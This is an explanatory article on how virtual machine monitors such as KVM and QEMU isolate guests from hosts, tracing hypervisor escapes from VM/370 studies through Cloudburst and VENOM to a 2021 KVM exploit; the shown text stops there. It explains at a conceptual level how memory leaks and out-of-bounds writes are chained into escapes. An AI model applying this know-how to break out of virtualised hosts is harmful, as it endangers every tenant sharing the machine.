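# Virtual machine isolation and the exploits that AI systems find in it

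## How a virtual machine monitor separates a guest from its host

A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs as a program on a physical one. It appears to have its own processor, memory, disk and network card, and it can run an ordinary operating system. The physical computer and its operating system are called the host, and each virtual machine is called a guest. The software that creates and runs guests is the virtual machine monitor, or monitor. One host can run guests for many unrelated customers, and cloud providers sell computing power this way. Companies also run code they have not checked inside a guest, because a program that misbehaves there should harm only that guest.

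All of this depends on the boundary between guest and host. If an attacker gets code from a guest to run on the host, which security researchers call an escape, the attacker may be able to reach every other guest on that machine. In 2026, researchers using language models found flaws in the boundary and turned some of them into working escapes. The boundary consists of a few processor features and a lot of software around them, and most of the flaws are in the software.

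Most of the examples come from Linux. Its kernel, the privileged core of the operating system, includes a component, KVM (Kernel-based Virtual Machine), that lets Linux act as a host. Felix Wilhelm, who described a KVM flaw for Google's Project Zero research team in 2021, noted that almost every large cloud and hosting provider except Microsoft's Azure ran on KVM.

### Guest mode and the exit

Guests are fast because their instructions run directly on the physical processor, but a few instructions must not run that way. Operating systems are written to switch off interrupts, install page tables and command devices, and a guest's kernel that did so on the real machine would take over the host. Early x86 processors made it hard for a monitor to prevent this. In *kvm*, the paper that introduced KVM, Kivity, Kamay and colleagues (2007) mention the instruction popf, which changes the processor's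 status flags. When unprivileged code runs popf, the processor leaves the privileged flags unchanged without alerting the monitor, so the monitor cannot step in and produce the effect that the guest's kernel needed.

Intel and AMD solved the problem with similar processor extensions. These add a guest mode with all the ordinary privilege levels, so a guest's kernel can run at the level it was written for. Host software chooses in advance which instructions and register accesses will interrupt the guest. When the guest attempts one of them, it triggers an exit, in which the processor leaves guest mode, switches back to the host's control registers and records the reason.

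On AMD processors, according to Wilhelm, the host kernel runs a guest by filling in a structure called the virtual machine control block and executing the VMRUN instruction. One part of the block holds the guest's registers. The other lists the actions that force an exit to the host and gives the address of the page tables that confine the guest's memory. On exit, the processor restores only three of the host's main registers, so the host's code must restore the others, which still hold guest values. Because the processor does what the block specifies, a wrong bit in it can break the isolation between guest and host.

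KVM uses this mechanism in a loop. The monitor, an ordinary process on the host, calls the kernel to run the guest, and the kernel puts the processor into guest mode. Chamarthy (2019), in *Micro-Optimizing KVM VM-Exits*, compares this to a jail in which the guest's code runs on the real processor until it meets a request it cannot handle. If the kernel can handle what stopped the guest by itself, as with a hardware interrupt or a missing page of memory, it does so and resumes the guest. If the guest was trying to use a device, the kernel passes the request to the monitor, which emulates the device and then calls the kernel to run the guest again.

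Each trip to the monitor takes time. In timings presented at KVM Forum (2010), one device write through QEMU, the most widely used monitor, took about 10,400 cycles, or four microseconds on a 2.6 GHz processor. A busy network card could cause many thousands of such writes a second. To reduce this delay, designers have moved work out of the monitor and into the host kernel, where a mistake does far more damage.

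### The second set of page tables

Guest mode restrains what a guest can do to the processor. Memory needs a barrier of its own. Programs on a modern computer use virtual addresses, and the kernel keeps page tables that translate these into places in physical memory. A guest's kernel keeps such tables too, but the "physical" addresses in them belong only to the simulated machine. The processor passes each one through another set of tables, which the host kernel controls:

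guest virtual address → guest physical address → host physical address

Intel calls these tables extended page tables, and AMD calls them nested page tables. *The x86 kvm shadow mmu*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, requires that a guest be unable to touch host memory that the host has not assigned to it. The host meets this requirement by leaving unassigned memory out of the tables. A guest may put any address into its own page tables, but if the host's tables have no entry for that address, the access causes an exit and returns no data.

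When Kivity and colleagues wrote, the hardware could do only one translation, so KVM merged both steps into a "shadow" page table and updated it whenever the guest changed its own tables. This required write-protected pages, a reverse index of mappings and an interpreter for x86 instructions, which added what they describe as considerable complexity. According to a comment in the Linux kernel source, shadow tables are unnecessary where the hardware walks both sets of page tables. KVM still keeps the code because guests sometimes start guests of their own. This nested virtualization requires three translations, but the hardware can do only two, so KVM uses shadow tables to handle the extra one. Wilhelm points out that KVM enables nesting by default on both Intel and AMD processors, so any guest can reach this intricate code unless an administrator or the monitor switches nesting off.

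The monitor can read and write all of the guest's memory, which is part of the monitor's own address space, but the guest cannot see the rest of the monitor. Device emulation depends on this access. A real network card fetches packets straight from memory, and the monitor imitates it by doing the same. Because the memory is shared, the guest can change a value while host code is working on it. If the host checks the value and later reads it again, the check may no longer hold. The flaw that Wilhelm found in KVM started with such a double read. The kernel validated a guest's control block in guest memory and then copied it from there, and a second guest processor could alter the block in between.

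### KVM, the monitor and the rest of the kernel

KVM itself enters and leaves guest mode, maintains the page tables, and emulates a few devices that need to be fast, mainly those that deliver interrupts. The monitor provides the rest of the computer, including disks, network cards, displays and serial ports. Each guest has its own monitor process, which Linux schedules, limits and kills like any other. QEMU has long been the standard monitor. Firecracker is a newer monitor that Amazon built to expose very little host code.

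A monitor can imitate a real device register by register. KVM leaves the addresses of the device's registers out of the guest's memory map, so that every access causes an exit. It then decodes the instruction to find the address, size, direction and value of the transfer, and passes these to the monitor. To reduce the number of exits, guests commonly use virtio instead, a standard interface designed for simulated hardware. According to Red Hat, a virtio device and its driver in the guest share queues in memory. The driver places buffers in a queue and notifies the device once by writing to an agreed address. The device then processes the buffers and sends an interrupt.

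The monitor relies on the host kernel's network and storage code to put packets on a physical cable and blocks on a physical disk, because neither it nor KVM can do so itself. It reaches that code through system calls, the requests any process makes to the kernel for a service. The code existed before KVM and serves every program on the host, yet it also reads data that a guest composed.

### One packet from a guest program to the cable

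When a program inside a Linux guest sends a short message, the guest handles it as any Linux machine would. 0xkato's *The Life of a Packet in the Linux kernel* describes the steps: the program calls send(), the TCP code cuts the data into segments, the IP code chooses a destination, the kernel looks up the hardware address of the next machine, and the packet waits in a queue for the network driver. All of this is guest code, so an attacker who controls the guest can replace any of it.

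The virtio network driver places a buffer in the transmit queue. The buffer contains a small metadata header, which lists work the guest requests from the device, followed by the packet. The driver then writes to the notification address, which causes an exit. According to Oracle's account of the same path, KVM recognises the address and wakes QEMU, whose emulated network card finds the buffer through the queue and reads it.

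QEMU has no network protocol code of its own. According to openEuler's *Analysis of the virtio-net Technology* (2020), QEMU writes the packet as a stream of bytes to a special file, /dev/net/tun. This file connects to the driver for a TAP device, a virtual network card on the host. The driver turns the bytes back into a packet and passes it to the host's network code. A software switch, either the standard Linux bridge or a program such as Open vSwitch, usually forwards the packet to the physical card's driver. If the host routes the traffic or translates its addresses, the host's IP code also reads and edits the packet.

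The metadata header travels with the packet, and its best-known use is for the checksum, a number that lets the receiver detect damage in transit. According to Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape*, guests often send packets with the checksum unfinished and use the header to specify what the host should calculate and where it should write the result. The host kernel therefore writes to a location set by a number the guest chose, and only a correct check keeps that write in a harmless place. PwnEscape, a flaw made public in October 2026, came from a check that was not strict enough.

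Many hosts shorten the route with vhost-net, a kernel driver that takes over the queues from QEMU. A worker thread in the host kernel reads the buffers and passes the packets straight to the TAP device. This saves a lot of work, since each packet's round trip through an untuned QEMU takes two exits and two process switches, by Oracle's count. Oracle also warns that vhost-net enlarges the kernel's attack surface and that a flaw there can compromise the host more severely.

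| Host code | Where it runs | Data chosen by the guest |
|---|---|---|
| KVM's exit handler | host kernel | register contents, the address and value of the notification |
| Emulated network card | monitor process | addresses and lengths in the queue, metadata header, device settings |
| vhost-net worker, where in use | host kernel | addresses and lengths in the queue, metadata header |
| TAP driver | host kernel | metadata header, packet |
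| Bridge or Open vSwitch | host kernel | packet headers |
| IP and checksum code, where the host needs it | host kernel | IP header, position of the checksum |
| Driver of the physical card | host kernel | packet size, requests for work by the card |

A host's attack surface is all the code that handles data a guest controls, across every device the guest has. This includes the code for incoming traffic, because the guest supplies the empty buffers and so determines where in guest memory the host writes. The size of the surface depends on configuration, and a host that offers no emulated display exposes no display code. The network card is harder to leave out, and Red Hat described it in an overview of virtio as the most complex device the standard supported at the time.

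### What the attacker starts with and what a flaw can give

An attacker can rent a virtual machine from a cloud provider and have full control of the guest from the start, without breaking into it. QEMU's *Security*, which describes what the project's users may depend on, therefore lists the guest first among untrusted parties, together with the disk images and kernels that users supply. The attacker can be expected to have root access in the guest, run a modified kernel, and send the emulated devices requests that no normal driver would produce.

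QEMU's developers promise isolation between guest and host only when QEMU runs with hardware support such as KVM and uses a machine type on a published list. They do not treat flaws as security bugs when QEMU emulates the processor in software, because much of that code was not written to withstand a hostile guest.

Malformed input can have very different consequences, and reports of "a flaw in the hypervisor" often don't distinguish between them. The mildest is a crash of the monitor, which ends the guest. Someone with root in the guest could have shut it down anyway, so QEMU's developers class such a crash as self-inflicted and fix it as a routine bug, unless an unprivileged user in the guest can also cause it. A crash of the host kernel is more serious because it stops every guest on the machine.

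Leaks of host memory come next. The leaked bytes may be another customer's data, or they may be useful only because they reveal where things are in memory, which helps with a further attack.

An attacker who runs code inside the monitor process has escaped the guest, by both QEMU's definition and the usual one. What the attacker can do next depends on what that process can access. To limit this, QEMU's developers recommend running it without root privileges and giving it access only to what belongs to its own guest. On Linux, they list SELinux and AppArmor for restricting which files and processes it can touch, namespaces for hiding the rest of the system from it, and seccomp for blocking system calls it does not need. This confinement can never be complete, because the monitor must make some system calls to do its job, and an attacker who controls it can use those calls to try to exploit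 a flaw in the host kernel.

Wilhelm stresses that an operator can sandbox a monitor, but that no sandbox exists for KVM, which runs in the host kernel, where an attacker's code would control the machine and all its guests. An escape through the kernel also works whichever monitor the provider uses.

Google (2024) set rewards for these outcomes in kvmCTF, its programme for attacks on KVM. A full escape earns $250,000. A write to any address in host memory earns $100,000, and a read from any address earns $50,000. "Relative" access, which reaches only memory at some distance from a particular object, earns $50,000 for a write and $10,000 for a read. Denial of service earns $20,000. The jump from $100,000 to $250,000 suggests that Google thinks turning the ability to write anywhere into a full escape still takes real work.

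### Memory errors, and why one is seldom enough

Most of the outcomes on Google's list begin with a memory error. QEMU and nearly all of the Linux kernel are written in C, in which the programmer must track how large each area of memory is and how long it remains in use.

In an out-of-bounds write, a program writes outside the area it set aside for some data and damages whatever is next to it. An out-of-bounds read copies the neighbouring data out instead. In the PwnEscape flaw, a packet held 28 bytes, but after the misplaced checksum its header gave its own length as 60. The kernel copied 60 bytes and so sent out 32 that were unrelated to the packet.

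A use-after-free occurs when a program releases an area of memory but keeps using its address, even though the system may give that area to another part of the program. Wilhelm's flaw led to this type of error. KVM keeps an 8-kilobyte map of which special processor registers a guest may access. A one in the map makes an access cause an exit, and a zero lets the access through. The flaw made KVM release the map while the processor was still using it. Once the kernel reused those pages and filled them with zeros, the guest had free access to registers that control the host.

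Neither error gives an attacker control immediately. The attacker usually has to overwrite an address that the program will soon jump to, so that it continues somewhere else. Modern processors don't execute memory that holds data, so the new destination generally has to be code that is already present, and the attacker needs to know where it is. Address randomisation is meant to hide that location by loading the parts of a program or kernel at random positions each time it starts. A write that would have worked before a restart then hits an unrelated location and probably causes a crash.

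Reading memory can help an attacker undo address randomisation, because the parts of a program move as a block. The distances within a block stay the same, and anyone with a copy of the program can measure them. If a leak reveals the current address of one function, the attacker can subtract that function's known distance from the start of the block to find where the block begins, then compute the position of everything else in it. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* reports an exploit that read host memory until it had located the monitor and undone the randomisation, and only then overwrote a saved address to divert the monitor's execution. Sometimes one flaw provides both the read and the write, but an attacker may have to combine two. An out-of-bounds write with a small, predictable reach can work without a leak, and the registers in Wilhelm's case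 gave power over the host by a different route.

### Containers, user-space kernels and two sizes of virtual machine

The most common alternative to a virtual machine for isolating a program is the container, a group of processes that Linux gives its own set of files, users and network connections. A container starts quickly and needs little memory because it has no kernel of its own. Its programs make system calls directly to the host's kernel, and a single exploitable flaw in any part of that kernel they can reach may let them take control of the host.

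gVisor, a system from Google, inserts a substitute between the program and that kernel. It is a user-space kernel: an ordinary process, written in the language Go, that answers the program's system calls itself and makes a much smaller selection of calls to the host. An attacker must normally subvert this process first and then find a flaw behind the few calls that remain.

A microVM is a virtual machine with its own kernel but only a handful of emulated devices. A full virtual machine may have dozens, some of which emulate hardware from the 1990s. The paper *Firecracker* describes how, before microVMs existed, providers of short-lived cloud functions had to choose between virtual machines, whose overhead might be unacceptable, and containers, which required a trade-off between security and compatibility because each system call an operator blocks may break some customer's program.

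| Arrangement | Kernel that serves the untrusted program | Host code within the program's reach |
|---|---|---|
| Container | the host's | most of the host kernel's system calls |
| gVisor | a substitute that runs as a process | the substitute, and the host system calls it makes |
| MicroVM | the guest's own | KVM, a few emulated devices, the kernel code behind them |
| Full virtual machine | the guest's own | KVM, many emulated devices, the kernel code behind them |

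The large number of Linux kernel flaws in 2026 has strengthened the case against containers. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* quotes a warning from the security company Depthfirst that containers are no longer a security boundary, and relays advice to run untrusted code in microVMs. A microVM guest cannot use most of these flaws against the host, because it makes system calls to its own kernel. It can still use some, because its packets pass through the same host network code as a container's, and reducing the number of emulated devices does not change that.

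In all four arrangements, guests also share the processor. Attacks such as Spectre infer a program's secrets from the traces it leaves in caches and other internal parts of the chip. One guest can use them against another even if the monitor has no bugs. Firecracker has no defence of its own against these attacks and relies on the host and guest kernels and the processor's firmware.

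## 1973 to 2006: why a small monitor was thought safer than an operating system

In the early 1970s a mainframe commonly served many people at once, and only its operating system kept them out of each other's data. IBM sold an alternative, VM/370, which gave each user a simulated mainframe with its own operating system. A monitor underneath divided up the real machine. Customers valued this mainly as a way to share expensive hardware. Stuart Madnick and John Donovan proposed at a workshop in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in March 1973 that monitors could also improve security.

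Their argument began with size. A conventional operating system manages files, users, programs and devices, and a hostile program can try to misuse any service it offers. A monitor only has to divide a processor, memory and devices among its guests, which handle everything else. Karger (2009), in *Securing Virtual Machine Monitors*, quotes their conclusion that a monitor is "less error-prone" because it tends to be shorter, simpler and easier to debug. Karger and Safford, in *Security and Performance Trade-Offs in I/O Operations for Virtual Machine Monitors*, call this the primary reason to think that a monitor can separate guests better than an operating system separates programs. A monitor loses this advantage if it grows as large as an operating system.

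Madnick and Donovan also argued that a monitor adds a barrier. *Hierarchical Approach to Computer System Integrity* (Donovan and Madnick, 1975) compares VM/370, which has three levels, with conventional two-level systems. A program that defeats the operating system on a conventional system can reach everyone's data, but one that does so under VM/370 controls only one guest and must still defeat the monitor to reach another.

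### What the second barrier is worth

Some invented numbers show the size of the gain. Suppose that an attacker has a 0.1 chance of defeating the guest's operating system and a 0.01 chance of defeating the monitor. If the two are independent, the chance of defeating both is:

0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001

On a conventional system with the same operating system, the chance would be 0.1, so the monitor makes the attack a hundred times less likely to succeed. One factor of ten comes from replacing a large program with a small one as the last line of defence, and the other comes from the guest's operating system, which the attacker has to get through first.

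The multiplication is valid only if defeating one layer makes it no easier to defeat the other. Otherwise, the second number has to be the chance that the monitor falls given that the guest's system has already fallen. Suppose half of the monitor's failures have a cause that also defeats the guest's system, such as a processor fault or a bug in code that both contain. These shared failures have a probability of 0.005, and each lets the attacker through both layers. In the other half, the guest's system still fails about one time in ten, which adds a little under 0.0005. The total is about 0.0055, more than five times the figure for independent layers. A Linux guest on a Linux host is prone to this kind of overlap, since the two kernels share most of their source code.

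A cloud customer has root access to the guest's operating system from the start, so doesn't need to defeat it. The probability of getting past the operating system becomes 1, and the probability of getting past both it and the monitor becomes 0.01. The monitor is still smaller than an operating system, but it is now the only barrier.

Karger also objected to a popular misreading of the argument. He cites a 2008 survey by the magazine *InformationWeek* in which 55 per cent of the technology professionals who responded thought a system in a virtual machine as safe as one on a physical server, and 20 per cent thought it safer. For a single system, he argues, this cannot be right. On its own computer, the system's security depends on its operating system. In a guest, it depends on the operating system and the monitor, so there is more code in which an exploitable flaw may lie. With the numbers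 above, the chance that at least one of them fails is:

1 − (0.9 × 0.99) = 0.109

That is slightly worse than the 0.1 on a separate machine. As Karger reads them, Madnick and Donovan argued that when several parties must share one computer, a small monitor controls what passes between them better than a conventional operating system can. They also argued that the failure of one guest's system exposes only the data that guest could reach.

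In 1976, Attanasio, Markstein and Phillips published an early test of Madnick and Donovan's argument, a study of how to penetrate VM/370 that Karger calls a classic. They found that the design's relative simplicity had been its best protection, which supports the argument. They also found that most of the weaknesses involved input and output. A guest on these mainframes wrote a short program of commands for a disk or tape drive, and the monitor had to check and translate that program before the hardware ran it. Sharing a processor takes little code, but sharing devices requires the monitor to interpret complicated requests from untrusted guests.

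### When a processor can support a monitor

All this assumes that the hardware lets the monitor stay in control. Popek and Goldberg (1974), in *Formal Requirements for Virtualizable Third Generation Architectures*, gave a condition under which it does. Their model is a simple computer with a supervisor mode for the operating system and a user mode for programs. When a program in user mode attempts certain instructions, the hardware stops it and passes control to the software in supervisor mode. This is called a trap, and it is an early form of the exit in modern processors.

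Popek and Goldberg required three properties of a monitor:

- Equivalence: a program in a guest behaves as it would on the real machine, apart from its timing and the amount of memory and other resources available to it.
- Efficiency: the processor runs all harmless instructions directly, without help from the monitor.
- Resource control: a program in a guest cannot change which resources it has, because only the monitor can allocate them.

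Isolation depends most on resource control. The definition of equivalence allows differences in timing, and this exception also turned out to matter, because guests that share a processor can learn about each other by measuring how long operations take.

An instruction is sensitive if it could upset these properties. It may change the processor's mode or the memory available to a program, or it may give a result that depends on the mode or on where the program sits in real memory. An instruction is privileged if it traps in user mode. According to the theorem, a monitor can be built for any computer of this kind on which every sensitive instruction is privileged:

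sensitive instructions ⊆ privileged instructions

The proof describes how to build such a monitor. The monitor runs in supervisor mode, and the entire guest, including its kernel, runs in user mode. Harmless instructions execute at full speed. When the guest's kernel attempts a sensitive instruction, it traps to a dispatcher in the monitor. If the instruction would change the guest's resources, the dispatcher calls an allocator, which determines what to grant. Otherwise, the dispatcher calls a routine that simulates the instruction's effect on the virtual machine. The monitor keeps control of the real machine because no sensitive instruction can take effect without it.

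*The Virtualization Theorem Ignored for Three Decades* summarizes the theorem as "All sensitive operations must be privileged." Popek and Goldberg proved only that this condition is sufficient. A processor that doesn't meet it may still support a monitor, if the monitor has another way to catch the instructions that fail to trap. The theorem also assumes that the monitor's own code is correct and offers no way to check it.

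### Rushby's separation kernel

The main problem with the security kernels that the American military sponsored in the 1970s was checking their code. A security kernel is a small core of an operating system that enforces a policy, such as never letting secret data reach users with a lower clearance. But the kernels did not stay small, and Rushby (1984), in *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems*, described them as tending to be large, complex and unstructured. A strict policy needs exceptions, such as a program that declassifies documents, and each exception adds trusted code.

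In *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, Rushby (1981) proposed treating a secure system as a set of separate computers joined by a few known cables. Physical separation would provide part of the security, and trusted functions on some of the machines would provide the rest by controlling what passes along the cables. A separation kernel only has to let these machines run on one processor as though they were still apart. It does not enforce a policy, so developers can verify it separately from the trusted functions.

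Rushby's method for verifying such a kernel, proof of separability, compares the shared computer with the imaginary private ones. For each guest, the verifier defines a view, the part of the computer's state that belongs to that guest. Two of the central conditions are:

- When the processor runs an instruction for a guest, the new contents of that guest's view depend only on the old contents of the same view.
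- When the processor runs an instruction for any other guest, the view does not change.

Further conditions extend the same idea to devices and interrupts. The verifier treats the known cables as cut and proves that no other connection remains. The conditions cover the contents of memory and registers but not how long each step takes, so the proof does not rule out signals sent by timing.

A kernel that only keeps domains isolated is close to Madnick and Donovan's small monitor, and Rushby counted virtual machines among the kinds of domain it could isolate. He also defined isolation precisely, which the argument that a smaller monitor is safer had lacked. Machine-checked proofs that a whole kernel's code meets such a definition came much later.

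### The VAX security kernel

Other developers tried to raise the assurance of a complete monitor. From 1976 to 1982, the System Development Corporation rebuilt VM/370 around a security kernel and called the result KVM/370, which is unrelated to Linux's KVM. Digital Equipment Corporation then tried to build a commercial-quality monitor for its VAX computers.

*A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture* (Karger, Zurko and colleagues, 1990) describes a virtual machine monitor for which Digital wanted an A1 rating, the highest in the United States government's criteria for secure computers. A1 required a formal specification of the design and proofs that the design enforced the security policy. The team wrote its specification in the language Ina Jo. The proofs applied only to this specification, so people still had to check by other means that the program matched it.

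Digital had first considered a small secure kernel with an emulator on top that would imitate VMS, its main operating system. The emulator would have cost about as much to develop as VMS, and Digital would have had to revise it every time VMS changed. Customers also wanted Unix, which would have needed a second emulator. A monitor imitated the VAX processor instead, so it could support both systems with few changes to either. The processor was also simpler than an operating system and seldom changed.

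The VAX processor, however, did not meet Popek and Goldberg's condition. Several of its sensitive instructions did not trap, and unprivileged programs could read and write entries in the page tables. Digital changed the microcode, the low-level program inside the processor, and added a bit that recorded whether the processor was running a guest. When the bit was set, those sensitive instructions trapped.

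The VAX's four privilege levels caused another difficulty, because VMS used all of them and the monitor needed the most powerful one. The team therefore ran the guest's top two levels, kernel and executive, at the real machine's second level and hid this from the guest. This left a guest's kernel unprotected from the guest's own executive-level code, but VMS was no less secure, because it already let executive-level programs switch to kernel level at any time. Only the monitor ran at the real kernel level, so no guest could access its memory.

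The team handled devices much as virtio later did. A guest wrote its request into an agreed area of memory and executed one special instruction, which trapped to the monitor. Imitating VAX hardware exactly would have required a trap for every access to a device's control registers. Both operating systems needed new drivers, which took what the paper calls "a small number of engineer-years".

To keep the monitor simple, Karger and colleagues left out features that they thought users could do without, including the ability of a guest to start guests of its own. They had made sure the processor would permit this, but judged that the software would add significant complexity to the trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the isolation to hold. Wilhelm's KVM flaw was in code for this same feature. The finished VAX monitor still came to about 50,000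 lines because, unlike a separation kernel, it gave each guest a secrecy class and an integrity class and enforced rules about which guests could use which disks. An attacker who completely took over a guest's operating system could, at worst, affect only the guests that shared its disk volumes.

The VAX team also had to deal with covert channels, which are ways for two guests to communicate through something that was never meant to carry messages. One guest might keep the memory bus busy or leave it idle, while another timed its own memory accesses and read the delays as ones and zeros. The separability conditions did not cover this kind of leak, and it is hard to remove because the guests share hardware. The team slowed these channels with a technique called fuzzy time, which made the clocks less precise by having the monitor randomly vary them, along with the moments when guests learned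 that a device had finished.

The monitor was fast enough for everyday work. On a typical day, about 40 of Digital's engineers and managers were logged in to guests on one VAX 8800, where they developed the monitor itself. But Digital cancelled the product in 1990, before it received an A1 rating, because too few customers wanted such a system to justify the cost. Karger and colleagues had described the market for A1 systems as limited, and American export controls could have made it smaller.

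### Monitors for ordinary PCs

By the late 1990s companies were selling monitors for PCs with Intel's x86 processors. In *Analysis of the Intel Pentium's Ability to Support a Secure Virtual Machine Monitor*, Robin and Irvine (2000) checked about 250 of the Pentium's instructions against Popek and Goldberg's requirement and identified 17 that were sensitive but did not trap. One of them is popf, which silently ignores part of a guest kernel's request. Another, sidt, lets any program read the address of the table that the processor uses to handle interrupts. In a guest it returns the address of the monitor's table, which is the wrong answer for the guest and also reveals something about the host.

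Developers found ways around these instructions. VMware's monitor examined the guest kernel's code as it ran and replaced the dangerous instructions with safe sequences. Xen, a research monitor from Cambridge that later became a basis for cloud services, required changes to the guest's operating system so that it called the monitor instead of using those instructions. Both methods worked, which the theorem allows because its condition is sufficient but not necessary. But VMware's method put a complicated translator inside the code that everyone had to trust. Xen's method is called paravirtualization, and Karger thought that the more a monitor relies on it, the more the monitor resembles an ordinary operating system.

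Processors with a guest mode, which Intel began to sell in 2005 and AMD in 2006, removed the need for either method. A monitor could now run an unmodified guest kernel without rewriting its code. *Intel Virtualization Technology (2005)* presents simpler monitor software and support for a wider range of operating systems as benefits. But monitors still had to imitate disks, network cards and displays in software, and the 1976 study had found most of VM/370's weaknesses in this area.

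Developers of commercial monitors kept Madnick and Donovan's assumption that a monitor is small enough to trust, but gave up much of the discipline behind it. Their products imitated whole PCs, including old hardware, so that existing operating systems would run unchanged. They generally did without formal specifications and, unlike the VAX team, did not try to close covert channels. Karger attributed many of the flaws found by 2009 to monitors being much larger and more complex than necessary. PR/SM, which divides up IBM mainframes, was the only monitor he knew to have passed even a medium-assurance evaluation under the Common Criteria, the international scheme for rating secure products.

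Some commercial monitors also relied on a host operating system. Robert Goldberg had distinguished monitors that run directly on the hardware from those that run under an existing operating system. VM/370 and the VAX security kernel ran on the hardware. VMware's first PC product ran under Windows or Linux, and KVM, which appeared in late 2006, made the Linux kernel part of the virtualization mechanism. When a monitor relies on a host operating system, the trusted computing base includes that system, along with its drivers and network code. Madnick and Donovan had compared a small monitor with a large operating system, but the isolation of a KVM guest depends on both.

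## 2007 to 2024: escapes found by hand and monitors rebuilt to be smaller

In early 2007 Tavis Ormandy, a security engineer at Google, tested whether monitors for PCs could withstand a hostile guest. He found flaws in QEMU, VMware, Parallels and Bochs, which emulates an entire PC in software. Some of the QEMU flaws also affected Xen, which reused QEMU's device code.

According to Hyde's *A Survey on the Security of Virtual Machines*, Ormandy ran two tools, crashme and iofuzz, inside each guest until the guest or the monitor crashed. Crashme executes random bytes as if they were a program, which tests how the monitor handles strange instructions. Iofuzz writes random values to random I/O ports, the numbered addresses an x86 program uses to control devices.

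CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists eleven entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities that cite Ormandy's paper:

| Part of the monitor | Entries | Products | Worst effect recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor emulation | 3 | QEMU, Parallels | guest stops or crashes |
| NE2000 network card | 3 | QEMU, Bochs | memory overflow |
| Display card | 2 | QEMU, Parallels | memory overflow |
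| Network socket code | 1 | QEMU | memory overflow |
| Power management | 1 | VMware | write to arbitrary memory |
| Floppy disk controller | 1 | Bochs | guest crashes |

The processor flaws only stopped the guest. In one, a guest crashed QEMU by executing an instruction that divided by zero. Seven of the eight flaws in devices and the network code behind them were memory errors. The emulated NE2000 card, for instance, accepted a packet longer than Ethernet allows, and other code then copied it into a space that was too small. Three decades earlier, Attanasio, Markstein and Phillips had found that VM/370's weaknesses were also concentrated in input and output.

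Ormandy (2007), in *On virtualisation*, gave another example from display cards. A guest can ask the card to copy a rectangle of pixels across the screen. If the monitor doesn't check the rectangle's size and position, the copy can run past the screen's memory and damage the monitor's data. Sending such a request normally takes root access in the guest. But Ormandy warned that some drivers leave the checking to the hardware, so an ordinary program might get a bad request through.

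Hyde claims that this work compromised every major monitor then available. The catalogue entries are more cautious, and the most serious one for Parallels lists running code on the host only as a possibility. SC Magazine's *Escaping from the virtualization cave* noted that many of the flaws, especially in the NE2000 and display code, applied to other products. A customer who switched monitors could therefore still be running code with the same flaw.

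Ormandy recommended switching off devices that a guest doesn't need and running the monitor with few privileges, as administrators already did with network services that an attacker might take over. He also advised keeping attackers from getting root in the guest, but cloud providers can't follow this advice because their customers all have root.

### De Raadt's objection

In October 2007, a contributor to a mailing list for OpenBSD, an operating system known for its attention to security, suggested that virtualization had security benefits. OSNews reported that the thread had begun with a question about running Xen on OpenBSD. Theo de Raadt, OpenBSD's founder, insulted the contributor in his reply and made two arguments.

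His first objection, quoted on Slashdot (2007), was that x86 virtualization adds "another nearly full kernel, full of new bugs" to a processor design with poor memory protection. He also thought it deluded to expect that programmers who could not write operating systems without security holes would suddenly write virtualization layers without them.

Madnick and Donovan could have accepted the second argument, because their case rested on size. If programmers left one exploitable flaw in every 10,000 lines of any program, an operating system of ten million lines would contain 1,000 flaws and a monitor of 50,000 lines would contain five. Five flaws are far easier to find and repair, but an attacker needs only one. A monitor of "nearly full" size would lose even that advantage. The dispute therefore depends on how much code a guest can reach, and Ormandy's results suggested that guests could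 reach too much of it in ordinary PC monitors.

The alternatives to hypervisors had the same problem. In *Poacher Turned Gamekeeper*, Wojtczuk (2014) reviewed eight years of breaking hypervisors and still called them the best available way to isolate malicious code. A sandbox inside an operating system, such as Chrome's, depends on that system's kernel, and he described the Windows kernel, with about 400 system calls, as a vast attack surface.

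### Cloudburst: reading and writing through the screen

Some early escapes from VMware involved no memory errors. Insinuator's *Analysis of Hypervisor Breakouts* (2013) begins its table of known escapes with vmftp, from 2007, which exploited VMware's shared folders. This feature gives a guest access to one directory on the host, but VMware did not properly check the file paths that the guest supplied, so a guest could name files outside that directory. In 2008, the security company Core Security found another flaw of this kind in shared folders.

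Cloudburst, which the company Immunity presented at the Black Hat conference in 2009, was a different flaw, in VMware's emulated display card. Much as in Ormandy's rectangle example, the guest could give a copy command coordinates outside the screen's memory, and the monitor would copy some of its own memory onto the screen, where the guest could read it. Related errors in the same device let the guest write to the monitor's memory. Immunity's exploit read enough memory to defeat address randomisation, then wrote where it needed to.

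Immunity included the Cloudburst exploit in CANVAS, its commercial tool for testing networks. Building the exploit took expert work, but CANVAS customers could use it without repeating that work. In *Virtualisation security and the Intel privilege model*, Ormandy and Tinnes grouped Cloudburst with similar flaws in the display devices of QEMU and Xen. They also showed that code for virtualizing the processor contained exploitable bugs, although few were publicly known at the time.

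### VENOM: eleven years in a floppy disk controller

Jason Geffner of the security company CrowdStrike found VENOM in 2015 while reviewing the security of several hypervisors. The flaw had been in QEMU's virtual floppy disk controller since 2004. It also affected Xen, KVM systems and VirtualBox because they used QEMU's code for this device.

A guest commands the controller by sending it a code followed by parameters, one byte at a time. QEMU stored these bytes in a fixed-size buffer and used a counter to decide where to put the next one. It reset the counter to zero immediately after most commands but not after two of them, so a guest could keep sending bytes until they ran past the end of the buffer. The guest controlled both the length and the contents of this out-of-bounds write.

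In 2015, many products added a virtual floppy drive to new guests by default, although hardly any guest needed one. On Xen and QEMU, a separate bug kept the controller's code active even after an administrator had removed the drive. Disabling a feature reduces the attack surface only if the monitor also stops running its code.

In *VENOM*, Geffner stated that the flaw may allow a guest to run code on the host. This is a weaker claim than Immunity's, which came with a working exploit. VENOM is good evidence that a simple mistake can survive for years in widely used open-source code, but the disclosure gave little indication of how much work a reliable escape would take.

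Device emulation remained the obvious target in the early 2010s, when it accounted for more than a third of the attacks described in vulnerability reports on Xen and KVM, although crashes were more common than leaks or takeovers. *The security state of KVM* (Bonzini, 2014) also reported on Andrew Honig's analysis of which parts of KVM's own code were most likely to have problems and how to expose less of them.

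### The 2021 escape through KVM

In 2021, Wilhelm published an exploit that escaped a KVM guest using only KVM's code for AMD processors. Every other public KVM escape at the time relied on QEMU or another program outside the kernel.

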